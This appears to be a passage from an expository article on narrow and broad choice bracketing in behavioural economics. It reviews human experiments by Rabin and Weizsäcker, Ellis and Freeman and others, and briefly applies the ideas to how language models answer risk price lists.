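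A price list would show the difference with the two coin-toss bets. Suppose each choice is between one of the bets and a sure amount, and the sure amount is the same in both choices. The narrow bracketer stops gambling once the sure amount passes −$10, while the broad bracketer keeps gambling until it passes $12.50, half the value of the pair. Their measured certainty equivalents differ by $22.50 even though they have the same preference.

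Economists describe the source of this shift as price variation across contexts. The second bet is worth −$10 alone, but it adds $35 for someone who already holds the first, raising the total from −$10 to $25. A narrow bracketer overlooks nothing when an item has the same price in every context. The closer a preference is to additive, the less the price varies and the harder it is to tell narrow from broad bracketing in noisy answers.

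Price variation also exposes a narrow bracketer to certain losses. Suppose the chooser who counts losses 2.5 times faces these two choices, and both count:

- Accept or refuse the bet that pays $200 or loses $100.
- Take a sure $140 or a 50% chance of $300.

A model that brackets narrowly refuses the bet, which it values at −25. It chooses the 50% chance of $300 over the sure $140, because the chance involves no losses and so is worth its expected value of $150. These choices give it equal chances of ending up with $0 or $300. If it had accepted the bet and taken the $140, it would have had equal chances of $40 or $340, which is $40 more in each case.

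The bet amounts to paying $100 for a 50% chance of $300. The chooser refuses to pay $100 for that chance but gives up a sure $140 for it in the other choice. Someone trading with this chooser could buy the chance at the lower price, sell it back at the higher price and keep the difference. Economists call this arbitrage.

One combination (first-order stochastically) dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of ending up above any amount, and a better chance for some amounts. Nobody who likes more money and looks at the total will choose a dominated combination, however much they dislike risk or losses. Such a choice therefore counts against broad bracketing, even if the chooser's preferences haven't been measured. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that unless a narrow bracketer has constant absolute risk aversion, some simple pair of independent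 two-option choices will lead it to a dominated combination. They also derive a lower bound on how much money a single mistake of this kind can cost, which depends on the chooser's preferences.

Choosing a dominated combination doesn't prove narrow bracketing, since someone who picks at random will sometimes choose one too. To test narrow bracketing, we also need choices that would count against it.

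### Tests that assume no particular utility function

Ellis and Freeman designed tests that can reveal whether a subject combined payoffs. The subject chooses from a set of options in each part of a decision, and the payoffs of the parts add up. The tests rely on a basic requirement of consistent choice called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks an option from a set, they should also pick it from any subset that still contains it.

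A narrow bracketer considers each part of a decision separately. If the same set of options appears in two decisions, once alone and once beside another part, it makes the same choice both times. A broad bracketer may choose differently because the other part changes the possible total payoffs.

For a broad bracketer, the requirement applies to the totals. Two decisions may look quite different even though every total attainable in one is also attainable in the other. If a broad bracketer chooses a total from the larger set and that total is also available in the smaller set, it must choose the same total there. It must also never choose a total when another attainable total is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

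One decision from Ellis and Freeman's experiment on risk illustrates the last condition. A die decides which of two assets pays. Asset A pays on a roll of 1 to 3, and asset B pays on a roll of 4 to 6. In one part, the subject has 10 tokens, each buying $1 of A or $1.20 of B. In the other part, the subject has 16 tokens, each buying $1 of either asset. A cautious narrow bracketer might split the tokens evenly in both parts and receive $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. Moving five tokens from A to B in the 10-token part, and five from B to A in the other, leaves the low-roll payoff at $13 and raises the high-roll payoff to $15.

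The subject can make an improvement of this kind whenever it buys A with some of the 10 tokens and B with some of the 16. A broad bracketer therefore spends all 10 tokens on B, all 16 on A, or both, whatever its attitude to risk. As with specialisation in trade, the tokens in each part should buy whichever of A and B is relatively cheaper there.

An extreme choice can be misleading when seen in isolation. Ellis and Freeman also had subjects divide money between two strangers on the same terms. In the 16-token part, the subjects they classified as broad bracketers gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other, which looks like indifference to fairness. In the 10-token part, these subjects gave nothing to the first stranger and $12 to the second, so each stranger received $14 in total.

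Comparing choices two at a time misses some inconsistencies. A person might choose x over y, y over z and z over x, and no two of these answers conflict. The full tests therefore check the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles of any length. The researchers arrange the same answers in two ways, first treating each part of a decision as a separate observation, then treating each decision as a single choice among totals. They prove that the first arrangement has no cycles exactly when some increasing utility function could have produced the answers under narrow bracketing, and that the same holds for the second arrangement under broad bracketing.

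The tests therefore don't need assumptions such as expected utility or a particular weight on losses. Passing a test shows only that the bracket could have produced the answers, and a person may pass both tests or neither. The tests also treat each answer as a strict preference, but risk-neutral subjects may be indifferent. In the 16-token part, every split has the same expected value, so a risk-neutral subject may split the tokens differently when the part appears again and fail the narrow test as a result. Ellis and Freeman acknowledge this problem, but only five of the 99 subjects in their risk experiment made choices consistent with valuing each asset at a constant rate.

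### Bracketing in part

The tests also cover the partial-narrow bracketer from the introduction, who mixes the two rules. In Ellis and Freeman's version, the chooser settles each part while taking the choices in the other parts as given:

choose x to maximise α × u(x) + (1 − α) × u(x + payoffs from the other parts)

Under the last condition, refusing both of the earlier bets on separate coin tosses is stable for every α when losses count 2.5 times. If a chooser takes it as given that it will refuse one bet, the other is worth −25 on its own, so it refuses that one too. This holds even for α = 0, which was supposed to represent broad bracketing. Accepting both bets is also stable as long as α is no more than two-thirds.

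To remove the ambiguity, the researchers assume that the chooser picks the stable combination that scores highest under the same weights. Accepting both bets then scores −50α for the bets taken singly and 25(1 − α) for the total. The sum is positive when α is below one-third, so the chooser accepts both bets below that value and refuses both above it. Under this assumption, α = 0 does coincide with broad bracketing.

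To test the model for a given α, the researchers treat each answer as a choice among lotteries that yield the part's payoff with probability α and the decision's total with probability 1 − α. The weighted formula is then an expected utility, so they can check it with an existing test for expected utility.

A more flexible model passes a test more easily because it permits more combinations of answers. In the risk experiment, a subject's answers could combine in more than 63 million ways. If we assume that subjects treat the two equally likely halves of the die alike, exact narrow bracketing permits six of these combinations, broad bracketing permits 12 and partial-narrow bracketing permits 35,797. Ellis and Freeman therefore assign each subject to the model that fits their answers while permitting the smallest share of possible combinations, after allowing for errors. On this basis, they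 classify most subjects as narrow bracketers and very few as partial-narrow bracketers.

### Narrow bracketing as a simplification

The revealed-preference tests classify people by their answers but do not explain why anyone would bracket narrowly. Zhang treats narrow bracketing as a way to simplify a hard evaluation, and shows that it requires relaxing the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers gamble P to gamble Q also prefers a 30% chance of P to a 30% chance of Q when the other 70% leads to the same outcome in both cases.

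The theory concerns risks from two sources, such as two bets or the payoffs of two periods. A function w(x, y) gives the worth of receiving x from one source and y from the other for certain. An expected-utility maximiser averages w over all the pairs that can occur. A narrow bracketer first reduces each source to its certainty equivalent and then applies w to those two sure amounts:

value = w(certainty equivalent of source 1, certainty equivalent of source 2)

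This chooser adds the amounts from the two sources only after removing the risk from each one separately. In our example, it replaces each bet with a sure loss of $10, adds these to get a loss of $20, and refuses both bets. Because w rises with each of its two amounts, the chooser always does best by picking the option with the highest certainty equivalent in each source, which is the narrow rule from the start of this section.

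Zhang keeps independence when the risk in one source changes and the other is held fixed. If the chooser's ranking of gambles in one source depends on the other source, independence must also hold locally for that source. For a chooser who ignores correlation, these requirements and standard conditions such as continuity allow broad evaluation and narrow bracketing of one source or both. A chooser who brackets only one source narrowly would treat one bet as a sure loss of $10 and consider the other in full, for a total of $190 or −$110. This chooser refuses both bets, as a fully narrow bracketer does, so the example can't distinguish between them.

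Zhang leaves partial-narrow bracketing out of the theory for two reasons. The first is that Ellis and Freeman found few people who fit it. The second is that a weighted average of the broad and narrow values takes more work to compute than either value alone, which defeats the purpose of simplifying. The second reason holds only if bracketing is an attempt to save effort.

The theory also separates narrow bracketing from correlation neglect, the habit of treating related risks as if they were independent. A chooser with this habit does look at the total but gets its distribution wrong. The coin-toss bets can tell the two apart if the experimenter varies the coins, again with losses counting 2.5 times:

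- A broad bracketer accepts both bets on separate tosses, refuses both when they win on the same side of one coin, and accepts both when they win on opposite sides.
- A chooser who neglects correlation accepts both bets in all three cases.
- A narrow bracketer refuses both bets in all three cases.

An experimenter who used only separate tosses could not tell a broad bracketer from a chooser who neglects correlation, and so could overestimate how well the chooser understands the total payoff.

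### Risk-neutral and nearly risk-neutral models

If GPT-5.6 Sol is as risk neutral as it was on the token gamble, no set of questions can show whether it brackets narrowly or broadly, even with more repetitions or a finer price list. The same is true of the other models that showed no presentation effect, if they are also risk neutral.

A clearly risk-averse model with no presentation effect would be more informative, but we still couldn't tell whether it had combined the payoffs. A certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens under both presentations could mean that the model brackets narrowly, that it brackets broadly and has constant absolute risk aversion, or that it assumed only one row would pay.

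Combining payoffs can't raise the certainty equivalent of a slightly risk-averse model by much. A risk-averse broad bracketer that maximises expected utility and faces independent gambles never gambles on a row where the sure amount is at least the expected value, because taking the sure amount keeps the average total at least as high and reduces the spread. On the token list it therefore switches to the sure amount at 10 or earlier, so its certainty equivalent is at most about 9.5. If Claude Opus 5 started from the 9.10 it scored in another experiment, combining payoffs could have raised its score by only about 0.4 tokens, much less than its presentation effect of 1.459. If that effect was an increase, something else must account for most of it. If it was a decrease, combining payoffs could explain it only if the model disliked the gambles more in combination than alone, which is the opposite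 of what happens with the two coin-toss bets.

Whether a model combines payoffs can affect its choices more when the gambles are for larger sums, because several frontier models value Mikaelson and colleagues' dollar gambles below their expected value as the stakes rise. But that pattern doesn't rule out constant absolute risk aversion, under which the risk premium also grows faster than the stakes.

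Random variation in a model's replies can make their average misleading, which is less of a problem when one person answers once. If a model bracketed broadly in half of 50 replies and narrowly in the other half, the average would lie between the two predictions and could look like partial-narrow bracketing, even though no single reply gave weight to both the present payoff and the total. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter would have to keep each reply's answers together.

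## Human experiments in which every choice counts towards the total

Economists and psychologists have tested bracketing in people for more than forty years, either by paying for every choice or by asking people to answer as if every choice paid. The best-known test uses two choices that tempt many people into a dominated combination. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, devised it, and Rabin and Weizsäcker later repeated it in London with small real stakes:

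- Choice 1: a sure gain of £2.40, or a 25% chance of gaining £10 and otherwise nothing.
- Choice 2: a sure loss of £7.50, or a 75% chance of losing £10 and otherwise nothing.

Both choices appeared on one sheet. The instructions told subjects to examine both before answering and explained that gains and losses would be added to their overall payment. An email the day before had promised each subject £22 for attending, partly so that any loss would feel like losing their own money.

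### A dominated pair of answers

Many people take the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second. This is what prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, predicts for someone who takes each choice alone, because it describes people as risk averse about gains and risk seeking about losses. The totals show what is wrong with that pair of answers:

| Combination | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
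|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +£2.40 | −£7.60 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +£2.50 | −£7.50 |

The second combination pays 10p more than the first in every outcome. Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory of broad bracketing under which someone could prefer the first.

The 10p loss comes from the first choice, where the gamble is worth £2.50 on average and the sure gain is £2.40. In the second choice, both options are worth −£7.50 on average. A risk-neutral chooser therefore takes the gamble in the first choice and may take either option in the second, so it never ends up with the dominated pair, even if it brackets narrowly.

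The share of people who chose the dominated pair varied a good deal between studies:

| Study | Stakes | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Small, real | 60% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | Large, hypothetical | 73% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, real | 28% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Small, hypothetical | 34% |
| Rabin and Weizsäcker, laboratory | Large, hypothetical | 54% |
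| Rabin and Weizsäcker, US survey | Large, hypothetical | 66% |

The mistake became more common when the stakes were larger. When every amount was multiplied by a hundred, which raised the cost of the mistake from 10p to £10, the share of subjects making it rose from 34% to 54%. This suggests that the mistake isn't explained by subjects not bothering to add up two gambles to save 10p. However, the large stakes were hypothetical, so subjects still had nothing to lose by being careless. Real payment made no significant difference at the small stakes, where 28% and 34% chose the dominated pair, but the groups had only 53 and 44 members.

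The 28% is a poor estimate of how many people bracket narrowly because, as Ellis and Freeman point out, we learn nothing about the bracketing of subjects who avoided the dominated pair. For example, 40% of the paid subjects took both gambles, which a narrow bracketer who likes risk would also do. Among all the paid subjects, 49% took the sure gain and 68% took the risky loss. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 33% would have given both, which is close to the 28% who did. We also can't infer from a dominated choice how narrowly someone bracketed, because Rabin and Weizsäcker extend their proof about dominated choices to people who give only a little weight to the separate payoffs.

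Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated the share of narrow bracketers by fitting a statistical model to their survey of the US population. They assumed that everyone has the same utility function and makes random errors, but that some people bracket narrowly and the others broadly. They estimated that 89% of the answers came from narrow bracketing. A version of the model in which everyone brackets narrowly predicts 63% of the choices correctly, while a version in which everyone brackets broadly predicts 49%, hardly better than the 45% expected from random choice.

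The assumption of a shared utility function is very strong, so Rabin and Weizsäcker also give a bound that does not need it. Two randomly assigned groups in the survey faced the same sixteen possible combinations of choices, grouped differently on the screen. If everyone bracketed broadly, the grouping would not matter and the two groups would choose each combination equally often. The differences between them imply that broad bracketers who prefer more money made at most 33% of the choices, however much their attitudes to risk varied. The finding that most answers were not broad therefore does not depend on the model behind the 89% figure.

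### What happens when people see the totals

In a combined display, the experimenter adds up the payoffs and asks people to choose between the totals. Tversky and Kahneman presented the two combinations from the first table as two gambles, with the amounts in hundreds of dollars, and every subject chose the better one. When Rabin and Weizsäcker offered all four possible combinations as a single choice, the share of people choosing the dominated one fell from 28% to zero in the laboratory and from 66% to 6% in the survey.

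People therefore did want the extra money, and most of those who missed it had not considered the total, even though they could see both choices and the instructions asked them to read both first. In the terms used for language models, this was joint presentation, and many subjects still did not bracket broadly.

Moving the two choices further apart made little difference. Some versions of the survey put the choices on separate screens with other tasks in between, although respondents still had to read everything before they answered. The share of respondents who chose the dominated combination fell from 53% to 44% for one pair of choices and rose from 36% to 43% for another.

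These two pairs belong to a set that Rabin and Weizsäcker designed to make the mistake more expensive. In the first pair, people could accept or refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and they also had to choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Refusing the first bet and gambling on the second choice leaves an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Accepting the first bet and taking the sure loss leaves an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. Half the respondents chose the worse combination when they saw the choices separately, and 29% chose it when they saw the totals.

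The researchers say they have no good explanation for the 29%. They tentatively suggest that the worse combination may appeal because it has fewer amounts to think about, or because a loss of $1,000 looks larger beside a gain of $100. Narrow bracketing cannot be the reason, since there was only one choice to make. So for this pair of choices, only the fall from 50% to 29% is evidence about bracketing. Without the 29% for comparison, a researcher would have attributed the whole 50% to narrow bracketing.

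Showing people the combined totals made them more cautious in the second of these pairs. Its first choice was between a sure $850 and an even chance of $100 or $1,600, and its second was between a sure loss of $650 and an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100. Taking both sure amounts gives $200 for certain, and no other combination has a higher expected total, so a risk-averse broad bracketer should take both. About a third of respondents did so when they saw the choices separately, and 72% did when they saw the totals. About half gambled on the loss when they saw the choices separately, but only 16% picked a combination that included that gamble when they saw the totals.

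The published choice frequencies show the same tendency in all the pairs that the researchers presented in both ways:

| Choices | Dominated, seen separately | Dominated, seen as totals | Highest expected total, seen separately | Highest expected total, seen as totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2.40 or £10; £7.50 or £10 (laboratory) | 28% | 0% | 51% | 89% |
| The same with $240, $750 and $1,000 (survey) | 66% | 6% | 18% | 72% |
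| Bet of $500 against $600; loss of $500 or $1,000 | 50% | 29% | 27% | 57% |
| Gain of $850 or gamble; loss of $650 or gamble | 40% | 3% | 47% | 85% |

When people saw the totals, they moved towards the choices with the highest expected total, which sometimes meant taking more risk and sometimes less. Both happened in the original laboratory pair, where the share taking the gamble on gains rose from 51% to 89% and the share taking the gamble on losses fell from 68% to 51%.

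However, a combined display both makes people look at the total and does the addition for them. Many subjects may have wanted to combine the choices but been unable to work out the result. To check this, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave their survey respondents three mathematical problems. Those who solved all three chose dominated combinations somewhat less often than the others, but neither this difference nor the difference in the estimated share of broad bracketers was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that numerical complexity does not determine whether people combine their choices.

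That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because three problems are a crude measure of whether someone can work out the distribution of two gambles. But the calculation only requires adding one sure amount to each outcome of one gamble, and a lack of skill should have produced a clearer difference between the groups.

### Experiments that narrow bracketing could have failed

Dominated choices can only be evidence against broad bracketing, but Ellis and Freeman derived tests from consistency of choice that can reject either narrow or broad bracketing. Each of their subjects made five decisions. Each decision had one or two parts, and the payoffs from its parts were added together.

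Besides the risk experiment with two assets and the social experiment with two strangers, they ran a shopping experiment. Subjects bought imaginary apples and oranges, and their earnings in dollars depended on the total numbers of each:

earnings = 0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)²

With this formula, there is no need to infer what the subjects preferred. Each subject also had a printed table of the earnings from every possible basket. In one decision, a subject had 30 tokens to spend at a shop where both fruits cost 3, and 24 tokens to spend at a second shop where an apple cost 3 and an orange 2. A narrow bracketer treats the shops separately, buys five of each fruit at the first and four apples and six oranges at the second, and earns $15.96. A broad bracketer considers the shops together, buys ten apples at the first and twelve oranges at the second, where oranges are relatively cheap, and earns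 $17.56, about a tenth more.

The table shows how many subjects passed each test of all their answers, and which model best described each subject. A subject could make up to two errors and still pass, counting each shift of one line on the answer sheet as an error.

| | Risk (99 subjects) | Social (102) | Shopping (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the narrow test | 43 | 44 | 40 |
| Passed the broad test | 0 | 10 | 15 |
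| Best described as narrow | 77 | 76 | 68 |
| Best described as broad | 3 | 10 | 28 |
| Best described as in between | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Not classified | 13 | 12 | 1 |

Between 40% and 43% of subjects passed the narrow test and 0–15% passed the broad one, while the later classification puts 67–78% in the narrow group and 3–28% in the broad group. In the published version of 2024, Ellis and Freeman report 0–16% for the broad test and classify 74% of subjects overall as narrow, 13% as broad and 6% as intermediate. The classification percentages are higher because the classification is less strict. A subject with three or four errors fails the narrow test but may still be closer to narrow bracketing than to anything else, once the researchers allow for how much behaviour each model permits. It would therefore be wrong to say that three-quarters of the subjects behaved exactly as narrow bracketers.

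Still, the answers to individual questions also suggest narrow bracketing. About three-quarters of the subjects in the risk experiment gave the same answer, to within one token, when part of a decision appeared again alone or beside a different part. Only eight of the 99 subjects came within one token of avoiding dominated totals in both of the two-part decisions.

The shopping experiment also bears on the arithmetic objection, because its subjects could look up their earnings in a table instead of calculating them. Of these subjects, 28% were classed as broad bracketers, compared with 3% in the risk experiment, so some narrow bracketing may come from the difficulty of the task. But two-thirds of the shoppers still bracketed narrowly. Ellis and Freeman suggest another reason for the gap between the experiments, that people are more inclined to combine choices when they see a problem with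 a right answer than when they are asked what they like. They also find signs of learning among the shoppers, since 52 were closer to broad bracketing in their second two-part decision than in their first, while 35 were closer in their first. The risk and social experiments showed no such improvement.

Neither explanation accounts for the difference between the risk and social experiments, which used the same numbers on their sheets. Ten subjects bracketed broadly in one experiment and three in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

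The shopping experiment fixes the utility function, so the researchers could estimate each subject's weight α on the separate payoffs, which is 1 for a narrow bracketer and 0 for a broad one. The best-fitting range included 1 for 64% of subjects and 0 for 24%. No subject's estimate fell between 0.25 and 0.72, so people either noticed that the two shops were connected and made good use of it, or didn't notice.

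### Extra work and insurance

People also bracket narrowly when the thing that adds up is work. In one online experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, had to decode sequences and could decode 15 more for extra pay. The researchers compared three groups:

- The first group had to decode 15 sequences for $2 and chose whether to add 15 more.
- The second group had the same options, described as totals of 15 or 30 sequences and the total pay for each.
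- The third group chose whether to decode 15 sequences for extra pay, with no required work.

A broad bracketer asks the same wage in the first two groups, because the totals are identical, while a narrow bracketer asks the same wage in the first and third groups, because the choice on the screen is identical. On average, the first group wanted an extra $2.07, the second $2.88 and the third $2.31. The first group differed clearly from the second, but its difference from the third could have been due to chance. People who saw only the additional work accepted too little pay for it, as if they would start it rested.

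When the researchers added 15 sequences to both options in every group, the three averages were $2.70, $2.99 and $2.74, in the same order as before but closer together. When people mind each further batch of work about as much as the one before, bracketing makes little difference to the wage, so this version was less able to detect how people bracket. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of the completed price lists because they contained contradictory answers.

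In a second experiment, the researchers attempted arbitrage against each participant, using three sources of price differences. When prices differed because the amount of money varied, 50.3% of participants behaved as narrow bracketers and 14.6% as broad ones. When prices differed because people departed from expected utility, 13.6% behaved as narrow bracketers and 46.3% as broad ones. When prices differed because people chose inconsistently from different sets of options, the figures were 26.3% narrow and 38.1% broad.

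Many people bracketed broadly in some of these tasks, but only three of 99 subjects did so in Ellis and Freeman's risk experiment. Perhaps the connection between choices is more obvious in some tasks than in others. Whatever the reason, there seems to be no single share of people who bracket narrowly, so a figure from one kind of task should not be applied to another.

Zheng and Zhou (2025), in *Too risky to hedge*, used price lists to test whether people notice that one gamble can cancel another. In their simplest example, everybody starts with €10 and can buy a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of paying €10. The price runs from nothing to €10 in steps of 50 cents. The researchers offered the same ticket in three situations:

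- As an investment, the ticket is the only risk.
- As insurance on a gain, the buyer already has a 50% chance of winning €10, and the ticket pays exactly when that chance fails. Buying it guarantees €10 before the price.
- As insurance on a loss, the buyer already has a 50% chance of losing €10, and the ticket pays exactly when the loss occurs. Buying it removes the loss.

Suppose a loss-averse person weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains and counts the price as a loss when the ticket doesn't pay out. As an investment, the ticket offers equal chances of gaining €10 minus the price and losing the price, so this person would pay up to €2.86. A narrow bracketer would also pay up to €2.86 for it as insurance. A broad bracketer would compare the guaranteed total with the existing risk and pay up to €5 in both insurance situations. A risk-neutral person would pay up to €5 in all three situations,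 so the test again cannot show how they bracket.

The two rules also predict different patterns across people. If people maximize expected utility and bracket broadly, those who are more risk averse should pay less for the investment and more for the insurance. If people bracket narrowly, someone who dislikes the ticket when it is an investment dislikes it just as much when it is insurance. Zheng and Zhou found the second pattern. People who paid more for the investment also paid more for the insurance, and those who described themselves as less willing to take risks in general spent less on insurance.

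The correlation alone would not persuade me to rule out a duller explanation.

Someone who tends to switch near the same row of every price list would also pay similar prices in every situation, whether or not they understood the insurance. But people paid more to insure gains than losses, which neither that habit nor completely narrow bracketing predicts. Zheng and Zhou explain their results by combining prospect theory with bracketing that is narrow to different degrees in different people. They estimate that many people bracket almost completely narrowly or almost completely broadly, with a substantial share in between.

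This disagrees with Ellis and Freeman, who found almost nobody between narrow and broad bracketing. Zheng and Zhou had to estimate both each person's attitude to risk and their bracket from twelve price lists, while Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment fixed the utility function in advance. Errors in the estimated attitudes could make someone who brackets entirely narrowly or entirely broadly look intermediate. But a person may also partly allow for an existing risk without working out the exact total, which seems more natural with insurance than with two shopping budgets.

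Zheng and Zhou's estimates also complicate the arithmetic objection. Numeracy is less strongly related to narrow bracketing in their individual estimates than in estimates for the whole group, and the relation between cognitive ability and narrow bracketing changes direction between the two methods. A correlation between skill and bracketing therefore depends partly on how researchers measure bracketing.

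Reminding people of other risks they face can lead them to bracket more broadly, even when they aren't shown totals. In a survey experiment by Guiso, described by Zheng and Zhou, people considered a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning €180 or losing €100. Those who had been prompted by the survey to think about the risks to their earnings were less likely to reject the gamble. The survey did not add anything up for them, so easier arithmetic cannot explain the difference here.

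### Samuelson's repeated bet

The oldest argument about bracketing concerns the same bet repeated many times, unlike the sets of different choices described so far. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some lunch colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but added that he would accept a hundred such bets.

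The hundred bets are attractive because their expected total is $5,000 and the colleague would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer. The chance of that is less than one in 2,000. Samuelson nevertheless used a theorem to argue that the colleague was making a mistake.

Let X be the payoff of one bet and u the utility of wealth. Suppose the chooser would refuse one bet at every level of wealth w that the series could lead to:

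E[u(w + X)] < u(w)

Someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they could reach during the hundred bets must also refuse the whole series. Whatever their wealth after 99 bets, the last one would lower their expected utility, so 99 bets are better than a hundred. The same reasoning makes 98 better than 99, and so on down to none.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the chooser would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth that a hundred bets could produce, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. The colleague had refused it only once, at the wealth he had that day, and he might well accept it if he were already several thousand dollars ahead.

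The chooser who counts losses 2.5 times does not satisfy the assumption. To this chooser, one bet is worth −25 and two together are worth 25. After winning the first bet, taking a second leaves the chooser with a gain of $400 or $100, which is better on average than keeping $200. After losing the first, taking a second leaves an even chance of a $100 gain or a $200 loss, which is worth −200, compared with −250 for stopping. The chooser who has taken the first bet therefore wants the second whether the first won or lost. Three bets are worth 93.75, and the value keeps rising as more are added. A broad bracketer of this kind can therefore consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred.

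Anyone who does satisfy the assumption under expected utility must also be extremely averse to risk. A chooser with constant absolute risk aversion responds to the bet in the same way at every level of wealth, and refuses it only if the coefficient a is more than about 0.0048. With the utility function −e^(−ax), no prize can raise utility above zero, so at that value of a no prize can make up for an even chance of losing $145. This chooser would turn down a coin toss between losing $145 and winning a billion dollars.

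Few people are that averse to risk, yet many turn down small bets with good odds. This is the small-stakes objection to explaining such refusals by the declining usefulness of extra money. It supports narrow bracketing, which can explain the refusals without extreme risk aversion. The loss-averse chooser above refuses to risk $100 for $200 when it considers the bet alone, but would risk $145 for $400.

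Under the standard theory, someone who applies expected utility to total earnings should be nearly risk neutral at these stakes. Only 2% of the choices in the relevant version of Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey matched that prediction. The survey's stakes were hypothetical, but Zheng and Zhou cite a study by Newall and Cortis of large, real bets on the 2015–16 English Premier League. Newall and Cortis found the same undervaluing of hedges as in laboratory experiments with $10 lotteries.

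### Repeated bets and how often people look at the result

If Samuelson's colleague was a loss-averse broad bracketer, other people should also accept repeated bets more readily once they consider the total. In 1992 Redelmeier and Tversky reported that people were more willing to invest when they saw a portfolio's combined returns than when they saw each asset's return separately. In 1999 Benartzi and Thaler found that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it when they saw the distribution of the total. These people knew it was a series when they turned it down, so they must have misjudged the total or not thought about it.

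Benartzi and Thaler also asked employees how they would invest their retirement savings. Those who saw the spread of long-term returns put more into shares than those who saw one-year returns. Shares often lose money in a single year but much less often over decades, so people who dislike losses find shares less attractive the shorter the period they consider. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and a short horizon "myopic loss aversion", and some use it to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds.

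In Samuelson's bet, the chance of seeing a loss depends on how often someone checks the results. It is one in two when they check after each toss, but one in eight when they check after every three, because they are behind overall only if all three tosses lose.

Gneezy and Potters tested for myopic loss aversion in 1997 by having people invest in a risky asset over several periods. In Ellis and Freeman's description, one group chose how much to invest before each period and saw the return after it, while another group chose for three periods in advance. The first group invested less, which fits myopic loss aversion, but the second group both made its decisions together and saw its returns less often.

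Moher and Koehler tested these two differences separately in 2010. When people decided how much to invest in a series of identical gambles, presenting the decisions together raised investment, while adding up the outcomes did not. Presenting decisions together had no such effect when the gambles differed or when people chose between accepting and refusing. The original finding thus seems to hold for a rather specific task. A price list differs from that task in both respects, because the sure amount changes from row to row and each row is a choice between two options.

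The effect of seeing combined returns may also be smaller in ordinary investing than in the laboratory. Zheng and Zhou cite a more realistic 2017 study by Beshears and colleagues, which used real funds and a longer period. It found that showing people combined returns did not lead them to invest more in shares.

All these repeated bets had a positive expected value. When the expected value is negative, repetition makes an overall loss more likely, and showing people the combined outcomes should make them less willing to bet. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 or costs $110. One toss loses money half the time, but a hundred tosses lose money about 69% of the time, with an average loss of $500. Somebody who enjoys the single bet may well reconsider after seeing the distribution for a hundred. The same applies to a weekly lottery ticket, whose price seems trivial until one adds up a year of them.

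Insurance is less clear, because it too has a negative expected value for the buyer. Showing the total premiums over many years makes the cost more visible, but the insured loss is also more likely to occur at least once over that period. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the loss and how the display presents it. A wider bracket need not make people more willing to take risks in any of these cases.

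## What paying for one randomly drawn answer does in theory

Paying for every choice is useful for studying how people bracket, but it complicates measuring a subject's attitude to a particular gamble, because the answer may depend on what else the subject stands to receive. Most experiments on individual choice therefore use random payment, which is now widely accepted, according to Baltussen, van den Assem and colleagues in *Random incentive systems in a dynamic choice experiment*. Wakker (2007) gives the main reason in *Message to referees who want to embark on yet another discussion*, a short defence of the method. If the experimenter pays for only one choice, there is no other payment for it to interact with. A lesser advantage is that the same budget allows larger stakes.

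Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2011), in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, show how paying for every choice can change what a chooser picks. Their chooser maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x and can take either $30 for certain or a coin toss for $100 or nothing. If asked once, it takes the $30, because that has a utility of 5.48 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. If it gets the offer twice and the experimenter pays for both choices at the end, it gambles both times, as the broad bracketer with this utility function did with the 20-token gamble. Economists call this a portfolio effect. If the experimenter pays after each choice, the chooser gambles first, then gambles again if it won and takes the $30 if it lost. This is a wealth effect. If the experimenter pays for only one of the two choices, drawn at random, the chooser takes the $30 both times, as it would if asked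 once.

### The answers as one compound lottery

Random payment removes the sum, but the questions remain connected. The draw that picks the question is itself a gamble, and its prizes are the options that the subject has chosen. A gamble whose prizes are other gambles is a compound lottery. Cox and colleagues describe it from the position of a subject who has settled every answer except one. With n questions, that last answer decides between

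(1/n)A + (1 − 1/n)C and (1/n)B + (1 − 1/n)C,

where A and B are the two options and C is the lottery formed by the other answers. The plus sign mixes chances and does not add money. The subject has one chance in n of receiving A (or B), and otherwise receives whatever C yields.

A broad bracketer can still evaluate this lottery as a whole. Take the bet that pays $200 or loses $100, offered twice to the chooser who counts losses 2.5 times, with one of the two answers drawn for payment:

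| Answers | Chance of +$200 | Chance of $0 | Chance of −$100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −25 |
| Accept one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −12.5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets now gives the same distribution as a single bet, worth −25. The broad bracketer accepted the pair under the pay-all rule, where it was worth +25, but now refuses both bets, even though its preferences and its bracket haven't changed. The second bet was attractive only because it could make up for a loss on the first, which it can't do if the experimenter pays for just one of them. For the same reason, it no longer matters which coins decide the bets. Two bets that win on opposite sides of one coin guaranteed $100 when both counted, but they are worth −25, like any other pair, when only one is paid.

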